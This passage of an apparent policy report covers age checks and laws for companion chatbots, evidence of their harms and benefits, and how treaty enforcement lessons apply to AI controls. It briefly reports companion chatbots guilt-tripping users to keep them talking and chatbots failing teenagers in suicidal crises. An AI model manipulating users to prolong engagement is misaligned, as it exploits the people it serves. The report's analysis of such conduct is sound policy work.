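2. The testers open accounts on their own phones without telling the company. Some of the minors give their real birthday and others a false one.
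3. They use the chatbot for several weeks for homework, games and conversation, so that a system based on behaviour has something to work with.
4. Some of the minors try common tricks, such as a VPN or an older sibling's face.
5. Adult researchers take over the accounts that passed as adult and ask for content the company says it withholds from minors. No child has to see the answers.

Auditors could then report how many minors of each age passed, how many adults the company challenged, and how long the company took to notice a minor. Nuclear inspectors already work with similar deadlines. A regulator might, for example, expect a chatbot to recognise 90 per cent of 14-year-olds as minors within a week.

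Auditors don't need many testers. If none of 59 testers of the same age passes as an adult, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of similar testers would pass. If 15 out of 300 pass, the estimated rate is 5 per cent, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Auditors would need separate groups for each age, because a system that catches nearly all 13-year-olds may miss many 17-year-olds.

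Recruiting real teenagers to take part for weeks is expensive, so researchers could instead run thousands of accounts with scripted conversations. But that would test whether a system recognises how researchers think teenagers write, which may differ from how they do write. The companies' own records would help, especially the number of people who appeal and win. But these records miss adults who give up and accept the restricted version, and minors the company never suspected were underage.

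## Setting age limits for AI chatbots in law

Character.AI set its own age limit, and OpenAI decides what ChatGPT withholds from teenagers. A lawmaker who wants to bind every company has to decide which products the law covers, what the age limit is, whether to shut minors out or give them a safer version, whether a parent can consent, how certain the age check has to be, and who enforces the law. These choices affect each other. For example, a strict age check will inconvenience few people if the law covers only apps that simulate a girlfriend or boyfriend, but most adults in the country may have to take it if the law covers ChatGPT.

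In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August. The best-known state laws require protections for minors, while the strictest bill in Congress would ban minors from using companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or character.

### The GUARD Act

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed it and approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Under the text that Hawley proposed for that vote, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), a company that offers a companion chatbot would have to:

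1. Require every user to have an account.
2. Freeze all existing accounts on the day the act takes effect, 180 days after it becomes law, and restore each one only when its owner proves to be an adult.
3. Use a method that can establish "with reasonable certainty" that someone is an adult. A typed birthday would not be enough. A phone's or bank's record would qualify if it came from an identity document, so a birthday that a parent typed into a child's phone would not.
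4. Repeat the check periodically.
5. Refuse access to anyone the check identifies as under 18, even if a parent would allow it.

The bill doesn't put a number on "reasonable certainty", so courts or the attorney general would have to decide how many 17-year-olds a face scan may let through.

All general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, would also have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human. A company would commit a crime if it knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conversations or induces them to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack others.

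The definition of a companion is the weak point. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an "emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do one of three things: persistently suggest affection, engage in exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user", or keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A role-play app with named characters clearly qualifies, but a general assistant might too. If a 16-year-old tells it that her boyfriend has left her and it replies with sympathy, she has made an emotional disclosure, and a court might well call the exchange an emotional interaction. The company could then check everyone's age, train its assistant to respond less warmly, or risk a lawsuit.

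The U.S. House version, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would require accounts and age checks for all general-purpose chatbots. It would also require every user to go through every checking method the company uses. A company that scans faces first and asks for a passport only when the result is doubtful would have to require both from everyone. The Senate text dropped this requirement, which leaves room for buffer ages.

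The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since May, according to the tracker wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act*, but the Senate had not voted on it by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill could still pass once Democrats control both chambers in the new Congress, because 13 of the 20 sponsors listed in the U.S. Senate record are Democrats.

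A competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, would create family accounts through which parents could oversee a child's activity, and would require teenagers to get a parent's consent to open an account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee approved the bill in August. The House and Senate have trouble agreeing even on broader rules for children online. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House passed a package in June, by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that leading senators consider essential.

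### Laws already passed

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and hours later vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not talk about sex or encourage self-harm, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material.

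SB 243's duties to minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives the company a reason not to ask. Another California law partly closes this gap from January 2027. Phones and computers will have to send apps the user's age bracket, based on a birth date that someone entered, and a company that receives the bracket will count as knowing whether the user is a minor.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The law requires yearly risk assessments and independent child safety audits, and companies must notify parents when a child turns off safety settings, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). It also sets time limits for young users, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed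 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The audit reports will be confidential, but the state's attorney general will publish a yearly report on them from 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

New York will restrict chatbot features for minors from January 2027. A chatbot may not tell a minor that it is alive or has feelings, pose as a friend or romantic partner, or encourage a child to keep secrets, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). Companies must apply these limits to every user they have not confirmed to be an adult, and must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't rely only on government identification.

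| Law | Products | Rule for minors | Age check | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (not passed) | Companions, with some duties for all chatbots | Ban under 18, no parental consent | "Reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult | US and state attorneys general |
| California (SB 243 since January 2026, then Adam's Law) | Companions | Break reminders, crisis procedures, audits, notices to parents | SB 243 relies on what the company knows | Public prosecutors, children and parents |
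| New York (January 2027) | Chatbots with companion features | Ban on listed features | Compulsory; unconfirmed users count as minors | State attorney general |
| Washington (January 2027) | Companions | Hourly reminders that the chatbot is not human, no manipulative techniques | Not compulsory | State attorney general, private lawsuits |
| Oregon (January 2027) | Companions | Break reminders, no rewards meant to prolong use | Not compulsory | Private lawsuits |
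| Idaho (July 2027) | Conversational AI in general | Disclosures, no rewards meant to prolong use, settings for parents | Not compulsory | State attorney general |
| Australia (March 2026) | Chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material | No access to that material under 18 | Compulsory | eSafety Commissioner |
| China (July 2026) | Services that imitate human personality and emotion | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent under 14 for other services | Providers must identify minors | Internet regulator and other agencies |

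The main British and European Union laws covering chatbots set no general age limit. Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web, that users share with each other or that produce pornography, but it left out some that only hold private conversations. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. The EU's AI Act forbids systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. In a non-binding 2025 resolution, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent. Italy already requires parental consent for children under 14 to use any AI system.

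An age limit below 18 lets in older teenagers, who have more use for chatbots and more judgement, but it is harder to check. Most adults have a document that proves they are over 18, but many 16-year-olds have nothing that proves they are 16. Requiring parental consent adds another check, because the company has to confirm that the person consenting is the child's parent.

Congress could still override the American state laws, but the leading House bill to override some state AI laws, the FRONTIER Act, would leave protections for minors in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

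### Evidence of harm

*Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes four deaths that led to lawsuits. Sewell Setzer, 14, spent his last months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Juliana Peralta, 13, died less than three months after she opened an account with the same company. Adam Raine, 16, and Amaurie Lacey, 17, had been talking to ChatGPT. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted them. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Setzer's mother agreed to a settlement in January 2026, so no jury will decide what caused her son's death.

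Transcripts make these cases stronger evidence than most anecdotes because they preserve exactly what the chatbot wrote to a child in crisis. But they can't show how often chatbots cause deaths. If half of all teenagers use companion chatbots, about half of those who die by suicide will have used one even if the chatbots have no effect. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate shows that many people in crisis turn to ChatGPT, but not whether it helps or harms them.

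A ban limited to companion chatbots also might not have covered Raine and Lacey, who used a general assistant. Raine first used it for help with his mathematics homework.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. Nearly a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. But when the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers later that year, only 64 per cent said they used AI chatbots of any kind, and 9 per cent used Character.AI. Companions are a type of chatbot, so they can't have more users than chatbots overall. The answers must therefore depend heavily on what the question counts as a companion, and the reach of an age limit would also depend on how the law defines the term.

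In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 20 times each, and judged 53 per cent of the answers harmful. This showed that the safeguards were weak at the time, but the prompts were designed to elicit dangerous answers, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six companion apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep them talking, for example by making them feel guilty. This is good evidence for forbidding such tactics, though not for keeping minors off the apps altogether.

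Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

### Evidence of benefit

De Freitas and colleagues also found in experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. In a Dartmouth trial, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or went on a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot group's symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average, considerably more than the waiting-list group's. But clinicians had trained and supervised Therabot,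 so the trial is weak evidence about entertainment apps.

The evidence on suicide is weaker. In a survey of 1,006 adult students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of them would have recovered anyway. It also missed former users, some of whom may have had worse experiences.

These experiments studied adults, and none took a chatbot away from people who relied on it. The effect of a ban depends on whether a lonely 15-year-old would then talk to a friend, to nobody, or to a worse chatbot. The staggered state laws may provide better evidence. Laws in New York, Washington and Oregon take effect in January 2027 and Idaho's in July, so researchers could compare the distress reported by teenagers there with that reported by teenagers in states without such a law. Deaths would be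 too rare to compare over such a short time.

### Objections from companies, parents and civil liberties groups

Some civil liberties groups object that age checks would make adults identify themselves before they could speak. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned senators that proposals encouraging age checks risk undermining privacy and constitutional rights, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*. People tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, so a leak that linked those conversations to a passport would be unusually damaging. Supporters can reply that the amended GUARD Act requires the check only for companions and that a token can prove a user's age without revealing their name. But the act doesn't require companies to offer tokens. New York's rule goes further by requiring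 companies to delete age data after use, though this protects users only if companies comply. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, complains that some laws require age checks while restricting the information companies need for them, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Companies and their critics disagree over how laws should define a chatbot. The Business Council of New York State argued that the state's definition was so broad that it would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get state rules to exempt some of their main products. A definition based on how a chatbot is marketed would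 exempt a general assistant that teenagers use as a friend, while one based on what a chatbot can do would cover almost every modern chatbot.

Restricting features avoids some of this difficulty, because a general assistant can still explain algebra to a 14-year-old as long as it doesn't claim to love her. But feature rules can be too broad. New York forbids unprompted emotional questions and the use of a child's personal details from earlier conversations. Read literally, this could stop a chatbot from asking a withdrawn child whether he is all right, or from connecting today's message with a worrying one from yesterday.

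Ambrose, who works for a think tank that counts technology companies among its funders, argues that blanket bans and age checks would cut children off from beneficial tools. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. In a 2026 Common Sense Media report, 86 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 used AI, and 57 per cent of those users had sought information about their health or bodies, according to Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). Some of that information is wrong, but a ban would remove the correct answers too. This objection to the GUARD Act is stronger if general assistants count as companions.

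The GUARD Act also overrides parents who think a supervised companion would help their child, for example to practise conversation. Its supporters can answer that parents often don't know what is happening. Nhando reports that none of the parents in the lawsuits knew, because the companies had no mechanism to tell them. That supports notifying parents, as the CHATBOT Act and Adam's Law would do, more than it supports taking the decision away from them. But a teenager whose distress comes from home may stop confiding in a chatbot that reports to his parents, and may have nobody else to tell.

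### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

American courts will decide how far these laws can go. Texas requires a website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The pornography industry's trade association sued, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. In his view, the power to set an age limit includes the power to check ages, and adults have no right to avoid the check. The burden on them is therefore incidental, and the law has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Court should have applied strict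 scrutiny, as it had in similar cases, because the law targets speech for its content. Texas would then have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

The GUARD Act's rule against sexual conversations with minors fits Thomas's reasoning fairly well, but its ban on companions doesn't, because friendship, sympathy and role-play are not obscene for users of any age. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. It dismissed the state's psychological studies because they showed correlation, not causation, and it objected that the law overrode parents who considered the games harmless. Both criticisms could apply to a ban on companions.

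A government could respond that a chatbot's output is not speech, since no person chose the words. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case, Anne Conway, declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could consider the question. But users also speak and have a right to receive information, so a court might strike down a ban even if it accepted this argument. The government could also argue that the law regulates a product's design, such as its memory or persona, rather than any message.

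Courts have split over similar arguments about services other than chatbots. In November 2025 a federal appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny and let Florida enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off social media with addictive features and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A month later, a federal judge in Texas provisionally blocked a law that made app stores check every customer's age, comparing it to making bookshops check everyone at the door. A companion ban with a narrow definition would resemble the Florida law, but one that reached general assistants would be closer to the Texas law. Mondaq expects legal challenges to California's new laws as well.

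### Protecting the user and protecting others

Age limits mainly protect the person who faces the check, whereas controls on weapons and hacking tools protect everyone else. This changes how many errors a lawmaker can tolerate. Suppose an age check stops nine out of ten minors. If they all face similar risks, it prevents about 90 per cent of the harm that the age limit could prevent. Now suppose a vetting scheme stops nine out of ten attackers, and ten apply. The chance that at least one gets through is

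1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65 per cent, and one may be enough for a disaster. An age check can therefore be useful at an error rate that would be unacceptable for access to dangerous biology. The comparison flatters the age check somewhat, because the minors who try hardest to get past it may be the most attached to a chatbot and the most at risk.

Adults can accept risks to themselves, and parents can often accept risks for their children, but nobody can consent on behalf of a pathogen's victims. It is therefore reasonable to let parents give permission for a child to use a chatbot, but their permission would not justify helping a teenager with a weapon.

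Keeping chatbot users' data to protect the public can put children at risk. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data to catch misuse. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August, would by default stop chatbots from keeping a minor's personal information for more than 30 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Ed Markey, wants to prevent chatbots from building a permanent memory of what children disclose.

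Governments need less international agreement on age limits, because a child in France is no less safe if Italy chooses a lower age. They can also forbid some chatbot behavior for users of all ages, such as encouraging suicide or making users feel guilty for leaving, because no adult benefits from it. They need to check ages only for features that adults may reasonably want but minors should not have, such as sexual role-play.

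## Responding when a rule is broken

A law on chatbots or a treaty on missiles deters only those who expect consequences for breaking it. Under weapons treaties, inspectors establish the facts and governments decide how to respond. Most failures since 1990 have been in how governments responded.

### From an anomaly to a penalty

A case usually starts with an anomaly, such as a broken seal or a particle of enriched uranium in the wrong place. Inspectors ask for an explanation, and a convincing one ends the matter. Otherwise, a political body has to decide whether the state has broken its obligations, what the penalty should be, and eventually whether the state is complying again.

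| Stage | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons | US-Russian arms treaties | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors or another state | Either government | BIS, customs, an exporter or an informant |
| Request for explanation | IAEA director general | Executive Council or another state | Joint commission | BIS investigators |
| Finding | Board of Governors | Executive Council | Each government for itself | BIS, or a court in criminal cases |
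| Penalty | UN Security Council | Conference of all members, or the Security Council | Each government for itself | BIS, a committee of departments, or a court |
| Restoration | The Board and the Security Council | Executive Council or conference | Both governments | The same committee, for blacklisted companies |

Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 of the 35 member states on the IAEA's Board hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 are elected for two years. The joint commissions under the US-Russian treaties decided by consensus, so the accused state could block any finding. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after its commission failed to resolve accusations from both sides. Drawing on that case, Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to raise concerns early and in confidence, because positions can become fixed once an accusation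 is public.

The committee for the US trade blacklist adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a company that has reformed may stay on the list because one department objects.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a party gains *G* from cheating if it escapes punishment and loses *L* if it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance of detection and *q* the chance that detection leads to punishment. The overall chance of punishment is *pq*, and cheating is a bad bet when

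*pqL* > (1 − *pq*)*G*

Dividing both sides by *pqG* gives the smallest loss that deters, as a multiple of the gain:

| Chance of detection, *p* | Chance that punishment follows, *q* | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.23 *G* |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 *G* |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 *G* |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 *G* |

With excellent inspectors and reliable punishment, a penalty equal to a quarter of the gain from breaking the rule is enough to deter a violation. If punishment follows only one detection in five, the penalty has to be 4.6 times the gain, and even perfect inspectors would lower that only to 4 times. Mediocre inspectors deter better than perfect ones if their reports nearly always lead to a penalty and the perfect inspectors' reports usually don't.

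The model treats *q* and *L* as independent, but governments hesitate to impose severe penalties, especially on a trading partner, so raising *L* may lower *q*. It also holds *p* constant, although a state can respond to a penalty by expelling the inspectors. It leaves out delay, which matters to a leader who expects to have left office before the sanctions arrive. Nobody can measure *G* for a government that thinks its survival depends on the weapon. The formula also assumes that punishment cancels the gain. If the cheat keeps the gain, the condition becomes *pqL* > *G*, and the required losses for the first and third rows rise to 1.2 and 5.6 times the gain.

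### North Korea and the right to withdraw

In 1992, the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The director general demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused again, and on 1 April the agency's Board found it in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. On 11 May, the Council called on North Korea to comply.

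Detection had worked and the finding took less than two months, but no sanctions followed. North Korea had meanwhile given notice on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains that Article X lets a member withdraw, with three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, if extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year, it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in exchange for two new ones of a type less suited to making bomb material.

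That deal paused plutonium production for about eight years. When it broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, claiming it owed only one more day of notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, more than thirteen years after the referral. It has tightened them several times since, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

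The notice period was meant to give other states time to react. If an AI agreement had the same three-month clause, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before the period ended. Negotiators could ask for a longer period, or for continued monitoring of declared chips after withdrawal, but a state that has decided to leave may ignore both.

### Iran, the veto and the use of force

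An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having a bomb. Sanctions, combined with an offer to lift them, restored compliance for a time. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped complying.

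On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it passed a second resolution by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In the fifteen months between the two votes, the cluster of H100s could have finished 15 runs.

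Russia and China voted against the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council for nuclear "non-compliance". A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

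The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed to prevent a veto from blocking penalties. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But the Council still had to approve the experts who would monitor them, and it never did. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that had 11 votes in favour, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). Russia maintains that the snapback was illegal. A Russian veto had also ended expert monitoring of the North Korean sanctions in 2024. Even when a penalty takes effect automatically, a veto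 can therefore still block the means of enforcing it.

The air strikes bypassed the Council. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the strikes had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but that a country with the knowledge can rebuild, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Inspectors also lost access because of the strikes. The IAEA withdrew its staff for safety at the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation a few days later. That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another critical resolution, according to a text that an Iranian news site presents as the IAEA's latest report (Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026).

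Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At that level it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran knows how much is left, though the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. A second war began in February 2026, and in November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out diversion, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors had gained access only to the Bushehr power plant, in September.

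On 5 December, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said that belonging to the treaty had not protected Iran's nuclear programme and that officials were debating whether to change the policy against nuclear weapons. He also said that Iran was not considering withdrawing from the treaty, according to Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país "existe un debate"* (2026), although members of parliament had put withdrawal on their agenda in October.

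### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. By mid-2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country. No other penalty or threat in these three cases achieved as much so quickly. But the government kept part of its programme, and the OPCW's director general later spoke of "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025)).

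Detecting later attacks was easy because victims and doctors reported them within hours, but attributing them took longer. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for several before Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate in 2017. The members of the convention then gave the OPCW the power to name culprits. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017 and 2018, and in April 2021 the members took away Syria's vote. In the model's terms, *p* was close to 1 but *L* was tiny for a government fighting a civil war. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 were a heavier penalty, but Syria still did not fully disclose its chemical weapons program.

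In July 2026, under Syria's new government, the Executive Council restored the country's rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026). The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that OPCW inspectors by then had a permanent presence in the country and could visit suspected sites and interview witnesses. The Council asked for concrete steps, not just a promise, and in the same session approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons.

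### Penalties for breaking AI controls

A government enforcing AI controls within its own country doesn't face a veto, and the penalties for breaking those controls are more certain than the penalties states face. Some domestic penalties take effect much faster than others.

| Penalty | Who decides | Time to take effect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or prison for diverting chips | BIS or a court | Years | Chips already abroad |
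| Trade blacklist | Committee of US departments | Months to years | Equipment the company already has |
| Suspension of a hosted model | Government or developer | Hours | Stolen or published weights, answers already given |
| Closure of an account | AI company | Seconds, once it has spotted the misuse | New accounts, other companies' models |
| Damages under age laws | A court, after a lawsuit | Years | The injury |

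BIS can fine an exporter about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a smuggler's profit is half the value of the shipment, a fine of twice the value is four times the gain, and by the formula it deters only if the chance of punishment exceeds 20 per cent. Shell companies that vanish after a sale have little reason to expect a chance that high. Deliberate violators also risk up to 20 years in prison, which probably worries them more than the fine.

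Established companies are easier to punish, but the process can take years. In July 2025, Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for sales it had begun making to a Chinese military university ten years earlier. Megaspeed stayed off the blacklist for more than two years after investigators opened its case. A buyer could train several generations of models in either period.

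Suspending a model is fast enough to stop ongoing misuse, but it punishes every customer, as the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos did. Closing an account is faster and more precise. But a banned user can return under another name, so closure works as a penalty only if the company knows who its users are.

Fines under the new laws on frontier models may be too small to deter. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is about 11 days of revenue, or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expected to lose weeks of sales by delaying a release might choose to pay the California fine instead.

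California's SB 243 lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That minimum is trivial for one child but would total $100 million for 100,000 children. A lawsuit comes too late to help a child in a crisis that lasts an evening. Sewell Setzer's mother agreed to her settlement with Character.AI nearly two years after he died. The threat of damages is useful mainly because it gives companies a reason to build safeguards that act during the conversation.

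### Taking back the gain

A penalty is much stronger if it also removes what the violator gained. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting children's data through a diet app without their parents' consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms built with it. A regulator could similarly order a developer to delete a model trained in breach of a rule. This would work if the developer held the only copies and auditors could search its servers, but it would not remove copies of the weights that someone had already published or stolen.

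Knowledge is even harder to remove. Officials can destroy a chemical bomb, as they are doing in Syria, but engineers who have learned how to train a better model will remember how, as will the engineers they have taught. Some penalties still matter after the weights have spread. Running a model for millions of users takes many chips, so a government can limit the scale of the harm by seizing chips or cutting off supplies, though it can't limit the harm one copy can do.

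Brundage notes that the Iran deal was meant to provide a year of warning, whereas a dangerous change in AI might take months, or only hours, minutes or even seconds. If the change is quick, a body that has to meet and vote cannot respond in time. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want most enforcement to happen before a breach, with fines and the seizure of illicit chips as a backstop. One mechanism they list is offline licensing, under which a chip performs a limited amount of computation and then needs a new licence code. A state caught cheating would not receive the next code, so its chips would stop working without a vote.

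Offline licensing would raise *q* considerably, because the penalty would take effect unless someone decided to block it. But whoever issued the codes could disable another country's data centres for any reason, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other that power. The chips would also have to resist tampering by a government, and no current chip is known to do so.

### False accusations and uneven enforcement

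Quick penalties increase the danger of punishing the innocent. Suppose a party that obeys the rule still has a chance *f* of being punished. The deterrence condition becomes

(*pq* − *f*)*L* > (1 − *pq*)*G*

With *p* at 0.9, *q* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.1, the required loss rises from 4.6 times the gain to about 10 times. If *f* reaches 0.18, the innocent suffer the loss as often as the guilty, so no penalty can deter violations.

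Araghchi's complaint is essentially about *f*. Iran is a poor example of an innocent party, since it had left questions about undeclared material unanswered for years. But the United States imposed sanctions in 2018 while Iran was keeping to the deal, and before the June 2025 strikes the IAEA had said it had no indication of a systematic programme to build a weapon. A government that saw both events could reasonably conclude that compliance offers less protection than its advocates promise.

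Accusations can also go beyond the available evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. In November 2026, Israeli defence minister Israel Katz said that Iran was developing chemical weapons, but not where or how far the work had got, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Iran called this propaganda. When an accuser publishes no details, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting a source or has no evidence.

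AI controls will produce many false alarms, such as when a replay doesn't match the original training job or when an honest security researcher's work resembles an attack. Penalties that are harder to reverse should therefore require stronger evidence. An AI company can reasonably pause an account on suspicion if a person reviews the case within a day. A trade blacklisting can bankrupt a company, so it needs stronger evidence and a chance for the company to reply. A military strike on a data centre needs the strongest evidence because it can't be reversed.

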